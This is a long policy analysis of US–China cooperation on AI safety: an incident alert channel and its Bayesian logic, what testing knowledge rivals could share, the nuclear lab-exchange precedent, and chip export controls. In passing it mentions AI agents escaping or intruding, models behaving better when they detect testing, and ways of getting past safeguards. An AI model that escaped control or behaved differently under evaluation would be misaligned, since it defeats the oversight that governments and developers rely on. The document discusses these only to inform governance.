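Of 200 such cases, 100 would be accidents and 100 would be attacks. Washington would call after 80 of the accidents and 40 of the attacks, so a call lowers the probability of an attack from 50 to 33 per cent (40 of 120). Washington would stay silent after the other 20 accidents and 60 attacks, so silence raises the probability to 75 per cent (60 of 80).

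Without a channel, Beijing would learn nothing from the absence of a call, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent. A channel makes silence more suspicious, so a government that promises to call and then doesn't may be worse off than if it had promised nothing.

The result also depends on how suspicious Beijing already is, so a bare assurance is least convincing in a crisis, when it matters most. In calm times, Beijing might put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. A call would lower that to about 5 per cent, and silence would raise it to 25 per cent. During a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might start at 80 per cent. A call would lower that only to 67 per cent, and silence would raise it to 92 per cent.

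Evidence would make the call more persuasive. If Washington sent records after 80 of the 100 accidents, and could produce convincing false ones after 10 of the 100 attacks, a call with records would reduce the probability that the incident was an attack from 50 to 11 per cent.

### How the channel could fail

The first danger is that a government could attack, call to say that an AI system had escaped, and use the time it gained to do more damage. If attackers and victims of accidents both called 80 per cent of the time, a call would not help the other side tell an attack from an accident. The best defence is to treat a call as a reason to delay retaliation but to keep repairing the network. Shutting out the AI system is the right response in either case, and a caller who objects to it reveals that the attack was deliberate. A government that lies also makes its next honest warning less believable,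 although it might accept that in a war.

Calls can also go unanswered. China refused the Pentagon's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, and the rules for that line allowed it to. A written notice partly avoids this problem because the recipient can read it without agreeing to a conversation or conceding anything. Regular test messages would reveal a broken line or an unstaffed desk. The sender would then know that its message had arrived, even if an angry government didn't reply.

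A government may decide not to call because it fears revealing secrets. An alert could show a rival what an American model can break into, or point Chinese hackers to an unfixed software flaw. A country that detects an intrusion may also prefer to hide how it did so. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Trust between them is low. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models, an accusation Beijing called "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

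A short form with times and addresses would minimize disclosure, and the sender could withhold details of a flaw until the software's maker had fixed it. Some incidents will still be too sensitive to report, particularly if they involve secret military work. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks practical cooperation should continue alongside competition (Xiao, 2026, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Such cooperation would be easier to try with alerts about commercial systems.

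Late reporting by companies can make calls between the two governments uninformative. A government knows about its own attacks immediately, but it learns of a company's accident only when the company reports it. Suppose American firms report so slowly that Washington can call Beijing promptly after only 40 per cent of accidents. If Washington also calls after 40 per cent of attacks, a call doesn't help Beijing tell an accident from an attack, even when Washington is being honest.

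A legal reporting deadline measured in hours would help, and so might some protection from penalties for a company that reports quickly but is wrong about the cause, though that protection should not cover the failure itself. Al-Sayed worries that a line between governments could distract from the companies' own responsibility, and argues that the line would be pointless without regulation to hold them accountable. The critics covered by The Straits Times also complain that the plan leaves out the private sector, which Godek and Elmgren would include.

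A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the victim often notices first, as Hugging Face did. The channel should therefore also let a government ask whether an intruding agent belongs to the other side. American officials could ask their country's few frontier companies in an afternoon, while Chinese officials would have to ask dozens. Every company could also truthfully answer no if someone had downloaded an open-weight model and was running the agent privately.

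## What safety knowledge can rivals share?

The United States and China could tell each other much about how they test AI models without handing over the models. Sharing test procedures, report formats and general findings carries little risk. The greatest risk comes from sharing model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and detailed results on weapons or hacking. Tests for dangerous abilities fall in between and are harder to judge, because a good test can also show a developer how to improve the ability it measures.

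In his November speech, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. If neither country intends to slow down, sharing knowledge is one of the few ways each can still make the other's systems safer.

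### Why safety research is awkward to share

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to explain how to commit a crime, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which customers pay for. An American company that taught a Chinese rival a better version of the technique would improve the rival's product as well as its safety.

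Testing methods have the same problem. Testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, because otherwise they would underestimate the danger. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products.

Other safety work exposes weaknesses. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards can be used to get past them again. A serious study of whether AI could bring down a power grid requires details of the grid that no government would show a rival.

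### Which research areas are safest?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, 2025) lists four dangers of joint work. Such work could make the most advanced AI more capable for everyone, help a rival catch up, or reveal secrets unrelated to AI, such as how a country protects its infrastructure. It could also let a partner do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

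They then rated four areas of research against each danger.

| Area | More capable AI for everyone | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
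| Methods for evaluating models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the best candidate for sharing because they mostly consist of common knowledge. The two governments could agree on what a company's safety plan should contain, or on how developers should protect their model weights, without seeing any company's actual security measures. The main danger is political, because states and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries, though Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese misuse of the process is the exception.

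Verification is also well suited to sharing, but for a different reason. It confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made, whereas an evaluation is meant to discover something new about a model. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular set of data, a verifier only has to check that claim. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what observers could learn. It let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the observed country knew in advance how much detail the images could show.

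Verification research still has risks. Inspectors counting the chips in a data centre may also notice its security systems. A country that helps design the checking equipment could build in a hidden way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The research would also be useful because promises to limit AI training are unlikely to hold without checks.

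Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. They compared ways to measure an explosion without either side having to explain how its bombs worked. The experiment helped two stalled treaties limiting nuclear tests enter into force.

The ratings are judgements rather than calculations from data, and they do not account for the benefits of cooperation in each area. Protocols may look safe partly because they achieve less. An agreed format for safety plans won't help a company that doesn't know how to control its model, and the research that would help is likely to be riskier to share. However, no area was rated worse than moderate, and the study does not advise governments against cooperating in the other two areas.

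American and Chinese scientists already collaborate on AI safety without waiting for permission. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. Published research is already available to both countries, so the governments only need to negotiate over what their companies and agencies keep private.

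### What worries both countries?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers read the documents in their original languages and marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. Two authors then rated how much the Chinese and American documents overlapped on each subject.

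| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attacks on a model to find its flaws |
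| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The two countries' documents agree most on fairly ordinary product safety, such as making chatbots reliable. They agree less on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, although these are a major reason for government talks.

The Chinese and American tests were very different. CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, tested whether models would produce information about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content along with gambling and pornography. American officials asked whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. A model that refused to name a poison but solved a chemist's technical problems could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

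China's position was also unsettled. A draft safety standard in 2024 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left it out. American developers wrote much more about models that copy themselves or escape human control. Chinese concern about this has since become more visible. In September 2025, a government standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework that made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

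Much of the American half of the comparison is out of date because it relies on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. That order required developers to report very large training runs to the government. China requires many AI services to register with its internet regulator and submit a security assessment, so the two systems were somewhat similar in 2024, but the US federal reporting requirement no longer exists.

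Documents are also limited evidence because a government may not publish all its worries, especially military ones. Siddiqui and colleagues admit that common ground is not necessarily where talks would be most valuable. They would therefore leave reliability and other commercial matters to standards bodies, and have the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep strong models away from criminals and terrorists. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations were already planning a protocol of best practices for keeping strong models from such groups, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* (2026).

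The two studies suggest that the governments face an awkward choice. Both have an interest in knowing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but the tests for this contain some of the most sensitive knowledge in the field. If they discuss only less sensitive subjects, the exchange may be one that companies could have managed without them.

### What could the testing exchange contain?

Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices", which suggests something closer to a shared protocol than to joint testing. A shared protocol would be easier, and it could be more useful than it sounds, because two laboratories can test the same model in good faith and get very different results.

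Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts. An American tester who allows one attempt per task would report a success rate of about 5 per cent. A Chinese tester who allows 20 attempts and counts any success would report about 64 per cent, since the chance of failing all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. An official comparing the two numbers would conclude that the Chinese tester had found a much more dangerous model. If both testers stated the number of attempts, the official could see why the results differed, and neither side would have to reveal the task.

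The next table sorts what the two governments could exchange. The answers are inferences from the two studies and from how testers work.

| Material | What the other side learns | Could they exchange it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures, such as the number of attempts and who marks the answers | How the rival measures danger | Yes |
| A common format for reporting results | Almost nothing | Yes |
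| General findings, for example that some models behave better when they can tell that they are being tested | What to look out for in its own models | Yes |
| Test questions on bias, false information or unreliable answers | Little that is sensitive | Yes |
| Techniques for getting a model's best performance | How to make its own models do better | Case by case |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | How to attack a product that people are using | Only after the developer has fixed the problem |
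| Questions and answers on pathogens or break-ins | Which steps are hard, and how to do them | No |
| Weights of a closed model | The model itself | No |

Testing models in different languages is a good place to start. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Chinese. The Chinese company Baichuan has acknowledged that its bias tests may miss prejudices that matter outside China. Testers in each country could supply harmless questions in their own language and point out translation errors.

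Letting foreign testers use an unreleased model would be much harder, because testing a model can look much like copying it from the developer's side. In both cases, somebody sends a large number of questions and keeps the answers. In September, three American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way, saying they had "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes). The agencies added that the Chinese government might have known, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. China has rejected the accusation.

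A limit on the number of questions a tester can ask would help, since a test might need several thousand and the agencies were describing millions. But the tester would still learn what the model can do, which may be the most valuable fact about it.

Computer scientists have also built early versions of a more private arrangement. The developer loads a model into a sealed computing environment, the tester loads the questions, and only the score comes out, so neither sees the other's material. But both sides have to trust whoever made the hardware, and Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that an American chip would keep their secrets from Americans.

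The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so American officials can download and test them without asking, and have done so repeatedly. Chinese officials cannot do the same with the strongest American models, whose weights stay on company servers. If each government let the other test one model, China would gain new access, while the United States would often get a model it could have downloaded. Washington would therefore want something else in return, perhaps the results of tests that Chinese companies have run but not published.

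### Who would do the exchanging?

The obvious body on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and works with developers under voluntary agreements. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Under its old name, it tested OpenAI's o1 model with Britain's institute before release, so it has experience working with a foreign government, though a friendly one.

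CAISI also assesses Chinese models for the US government and publishes how far they trail American ones. This might make Beijing wary, because Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether anything they told CAISI about their testing would appear in its next assessment.

The nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. They can do research and meet foreign experts, but the association cannot compel companies to act or make commitments for the Chinese government.

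China's internet regulator holds the power to compel companies. CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, runs tests and in 2024 persuaded 17 Chinese companies to sign voluntary safety commitments. An American delegation that met only the association would therefore talk to people who know the subject well but may not have the test results. If it met only the regulator, it would probably hear a lot about illegal content.

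A sensible first meeting would bring together testers from CAISI and CAICT, along with someone from the Chinese regulator. The two teams could separately test the same open-weight model and compare their reports. Since anyone can download the model, neither country would be giving the other access to it. The comparison would mostly show how their methods differ.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has helped nuclear rivals with safety before. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. The United States gained from Soviet locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Bucknall and colleagues take the case from *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study of safety assistance between nuclear rivals by the political scientist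 Jeffrey Ding.

The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Later locks were more complicated and sat deep inside the warhead, so helping another country install them would have meant discussing the warhead's design. The Clinton administration reportedly didn't share the technology with China in the early 1990s for this reason.

AI safety knowledge varies in the same way. A rule such as "test the model with its safeguards switched off too" fits in a sentence. Testing properly whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists who know which steps defeat most amateurs. A Chinese team would probably have to spend weeks with such specialists to learn how to do it well, and the US government would rather keep its experts at home.

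In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes contact between American and Chinese nuclear scientists, beginning in the 1970s. In July 1978, a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. At a dinner in Washington in January 1979, the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, chatted with a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

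Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. With his hosts' permission, he collected rock samples in the tunnels and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. According to an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what visitors learned about the tunnels' depth and geology later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese explosions more precisely. In return, the Americans offered their knowledge of tracking nuclear material and verifying arms control.

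A formal programme between American and Chinese laboratories followed. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates it to July 1994, when a State Department official asked the Energy Department to set up contacts between them. From 1995 to 1998, scientists from the two countries worked on verifying arms control and on guarding nuclear material against theft. In 1998 they set up a joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for protecting and counting such material.

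In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite exports had helped China's missiles. The committee widened its inquiry to computers and nuclear weapons, and released a public version of its report on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The report accused China of stealing secrets about American warheads and of using the laboratory exchanges to collect them, and the exchange programme ended as a result.

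China's foreign ministry replied that it had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association. American scholars were also critical. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) disputed the committee's evidence and conclusions in *The Cox Committee Report*. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* rejects the suggestion that scientists met without supervision and describes "elaborate controls" in place from the start.

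China may have stolen secrets without using the exchanges to do so. An American intelligence assessment in April 1999 concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its programme. It could not determine how much China owed to espionage and how much to conversations, published material or its own work. The American government also had no agreed account of the exchanges' benefits and harms, so their supporters had little to say once the Cox report appeared.

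The two sides' later judgements differ just as much. Hecker credits cooperation with helping China build a modern nuclear regulator and take better care of its nuclear material, and thinks Americans who attribute China's weapons to theft underestimate its scientists. He directed Los Alamos for much of the period and is defending work he believed in. By contrast, New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the Chinese nuclear industry's growth to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology, and warns that the industry has grown too fast for its regulators to keep up.

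Cooperation on civilian nuclear security outlasted the contacts between weapons laboratories. The two governments continued it under a separate agreement, and in 2016 a nuclear security training centre opened in Beijing with American support. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, proposed reviving the laboratory exchanges, starting with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

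An AI exchange would probably face its own Cox report eventually, particularly after the accusations of copying in September. Officials could prepare by recording what they gave, received and refused, and by regularly showing that record to the relevant committees in Congress. The laboratories had controls too, but these were unlikely to reassure members of Congress who had never heard of them.

### What have unofficial talks contributed?

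Scientists and former officials from the two countries began discussing AI before their governments did. The best-known of these unofficial (Track 2) meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in Britain in October 2023, and a series between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019 and focuses on national security.

Supporters of these unofficial talks sometimes credit them with influencing official texts, but this is hard to prove. The case would be strong if a government adopted a distinctive idea soon after an unofficial group proposed it and no official had suggested it earlier. None of the obvious examples clearly meets these conditions.

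In its first statement, IDAIS called for "coordinated global action" on AI safety research and governance. Within days, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control" (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). The British government, which hosted the summit, had already said in September that it would focus on misuse and loss of control, so the scientists and the diplomats were probably drawing on the same debate.

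The same IDAIS statement included the far more distinctive proposal that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The origin of that figure would have been fairly obvious in an official text, but it did not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or in the American and Chinese texts of September 2026.

At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without approval and deceiving regulators. CAICT later used the term in its safety tests for a category that included hazardous chemicals. The shared term is only weak evidence that the scientists influenced CAICT, because Chinese officials were using "red line" for many kinds of prohibitions long before anyone applied it to AI.

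The 2024 statement in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons is a better candidate for an agreement that unofficial talks influenced. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing military AI for five years by then. But the Biden administration had already published a similar policy for American forces in 2022, so the wording need not have come from the talks. The talks may have helped Chinese officials to accept it, but only those officials could say whether they did.

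Henry Kissinger discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023, and four months later Xi and Biden agreed to hold government talks on the subject. Kissinger plainly had access to Xi, but by then American officials had their own reasons to want such talks, so it is hard to tell whether his visit contributed to the agreement.

The influence of Track 2 on research is easier to trace. IDAIS participants discussed verification in Venice in September 2024, and Bucknall and colleagues cite that meeting as a reason to examine the subject. Siddiqui, a lead author of both studies, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so the studies' recommendations for more dialogue may reflect some enthusiasm for it.

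Unofficial talks may influence policy mainly through the people who attend them. Fu Ying, who has led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, is a former vice foreign minister. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua, has signed IDAIS statements and been involved with China's AI safety association. Either could take an idea from a meeting to a Chinese ministry in person. If the ministry adopted it, officials there would have little reason to say where it came from.

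## Can cooperation last alongside competition and export controls?

US–China talks on AI safety have so far continued despite American efforts to slow China's AI. In November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips. Beijing threatened to retaliate but went ahead with the summit and did not publicly cancel any AI talks. The cooperation is modest, and neither government has offered to slow its own AI development.

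US Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks with China, and his department also directed the writing of the November rule. He treats the two jobs as compatible. Beijing says Washington uses national security as an excuse to hold back Chinese technology, and some Chinese commentators suspect that safety talks could serve the same purpose.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. In May it confirmed that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign data centre without receiving any chips. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover this service,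 according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The new rule is meant to close that route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS said that companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule's main provision applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from restricted countries more than 12 million units of computing power on BIS's scale for rating chips, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The restricted countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau.

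A second provision now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. The requirement applies whatever the chips' use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States.

The cases in this table are invented.

| Case | Does the supplier need a licence? |
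|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan will rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company | Yes |
| Two linked centres in Japan will rent the company 500 each | Yes, because BIS adds them together |
| A centre in Japan will rent the company 500 of its 10,000 chips | No |
| A Chinese shopping site will rent 2,000 chips in Japan, only to recommend products | No, if the exporter reports it to BIS |
| A Malaysian company buys chips for its own data centre and has no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the destination |
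| An American company does the same in Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports every month |

BIS also tried to block the obvious ways around the rule. A data centre that imports chips for local customers needs permission to rent them to a Chinese company later. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

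BIS will decide each licence application separately, so the rule is not a complete ban. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. While tightening controls on rented chips, BIS also formally scrapped President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced and which included an export control on model weights.

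The new rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS had asked Congress to extend its powers to cloud computing through the Remote Access Security Act. Congress has not passed the act, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule without it.

### H200 sales to China

Washington allows some sales of the same chips to China itself. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would permit exports of the H200, and in January BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse them and began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, as it explained in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must show that American customers have enough chips, submit the product for independent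 testing in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote users.

So a Chinese company can apply to buy H200s for use in Shanghai, while a Japanese data centre may need permission to rent that company the same chips. This combination makes more sense as a way to let BIS decide who gets large amounts of computing power than as a way to deny China the chips altogether.

China has not bought many H200 chips. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that the "paucity" of orders was due to China developing its own chips, and that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports (Mint). Beijing's policy seems to be part of the reason. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation paper, reports that Nvidia was still seeking the Chinese government's approval to sell the H200 in China at the time of the May summit (Harding, 2026). If China expects the United States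 to cut off supplies again, it has good reason to prefer domestic chips, even if they are worse.

### Is this containment?

China's foreign ministry responded to the November rule the next day. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described American practices as "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for applying American law to dealings between other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and asked Washington to return to consultation. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

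Neither ministry named the countermeasures, but China could obviously let its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire later in November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thought Beijing should hold off on restricting rare earths because restrictions would end the trade truce.

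Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, called the US rule restricting China's access to AI chips part of a "policy of technological containment" and attributed the policy to domestic pressure and rivalry between departments (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

The low threshold gives the charge some support. Leading companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so a limit of about 750 chips affects many Chinese businesses that are far from building a dangerous system. BIS can reply that a developer could split a large project among many small rentals, and that the exemption for shopping recommendations spares some harmless uses. Bessent defends the American lead on security grounds, but a policy can be motivated by security and still be containment, as American policy towards the Soviet Union was.

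### Copied models and banned ones

The two governments are also arguing about the copying of AI models. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy US systems. China replied that Washington wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

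The dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. China now argues that banning it would be an unfair trading practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models in China, so Chinese developers are accused of copying products that the makers won't sell them. This helps explain why Beijing presents the issue as one of monopoly, though it doesn't justify the copying.

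In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, fearing that user data could reach the Chinese government. The order also covers tools that others have built on DeepSeek's open-source code, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Open models are among China's biggest successes in AI. Trivium estimates that roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones. If American negotiators raise the misuse of open-weight models, Beijing could easily take it as an attack on that success.

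### Bessent's case for keeping them apart

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent stressed that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would cooperate where an accident could hurt both and compete everywhere else.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) offer a more detailed version in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the talks to cover cyber threats, AI help with making weapons, and unreliable systems. The two sides would exchange technical practices without negotiating, and would not discuss export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, makes a similar case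 and warns that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips".

Events in 2026 give this position some support. Washington announced or confirmed a technology restriction within about a month of each of the year's first three Trump–Xi summits, and the two governments kept talking. Even the trade talks continued after the November rule. American and Chinese officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm products, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). In 2022, by contrast, China suspended talks on maritime safety and drugs over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

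But the formal separation is weak. The AI talks began inside the trade consultations, and Bessent and He Lifeng lead both. Some Americans also promote the talks as a way to learn about a competitor. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials expect the talks to give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads that will probably share less at the next meeting.

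The two countries could realistically keep safety cooperation separate from export controls when they share warnings and many test methods, but this would be close to impossible for limits on computing power. An alert about a runaway AI agent reveals little about chips. To check a limit on training, however, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips China has and where they are, and American officials could use that information to find smuggled chips.

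### McGuire's ceiling

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, VOA reported. He still thinks dialogue can help each side understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

Events since September mostly fit his view. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is still unwritten, and the incident channel has no published threshold. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was just as doubtful, telling Bloomberg that summits in general were unlikely to bring "any substantive change" to the relationship, although he called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year.

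However, two months is a short time in which to judge how far cooperation can go. A written definition of "incident" would go beyond the September texts without requiring either side to give up any chips. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the leaders did not need a formal agreement and only had to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries".

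People who want more cooperation often expect a serious accident to change both governments' minds. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says a major security incident might persuade Beijing to control the release of open-weight models, but China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about what had happened. An accident could therefore lead to tighter Chinese rules and less cooperation.

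### Would talks give Beijing leverage?

American critics worry that a government that values a dialogue will make concessions to keep it. Harding made this argument in June about arms sales to Taiwan, which Trump had called a "very good negotiating chip". Harding wrote that China might ask for a delay in arms sales in exchange for letting American officials meet their Chinese counterparts. He was not writing about AI, but Beijing could similarly offer to attend an AI session if BIS postponed a rule on chips.

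The United States has already bargained with one export control. Its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) records that the United States suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025 as part of trade negotiations with China. The suspension was not in return for concessions on AI safety, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude from it that American export controls were negotiable.

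The November rule is the best evidence that the prospect of losing talks doesn't necessarily stop the US from issuing export controls. Washington released it days before a summit, with an AI session supposedly due the same month. But this is only one case, and a biased one, because the public sees the controls that BIS issues but would see little trace of any that officials quietly dropped to protect a meeting.

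Leaving export controls off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, would help somewhat. It would also help if Washington valued the incident channel no more than Beijing did, because neither side gains much bargaining leverage from a channel that both need equally.

### Do Chinese officials want containment to end first?

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Xi made a milder version of this argument in July, when he said that AI must always be under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others".

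Chinese officials have not said that the United States must end its export controls before any cooperation can take place. The commerce ministry asked for consultation in November, and neither it nor the foreign ministry mentioned the AI talks in its response to the chip rule. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

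Chinese institutions have been similarly flexible. In 2025 an article in the state newspaper China Daily called competition "natural and healthy" and said it "does not preclude cooperation on guardrails", which is very close to Bessent's view. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a university institute in Beijing, argued that the two countries had no real choice but to cooperate, and that the question was where they could do so.

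In practice, Beijing therefore seems to think containment limits how far cooperation can go. This leaves room for an incident channel but much less for a common standard on dangerous models, because China would have to trust Washington not to use the standard to justify further restrictions. Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

### Why neither government will slow down

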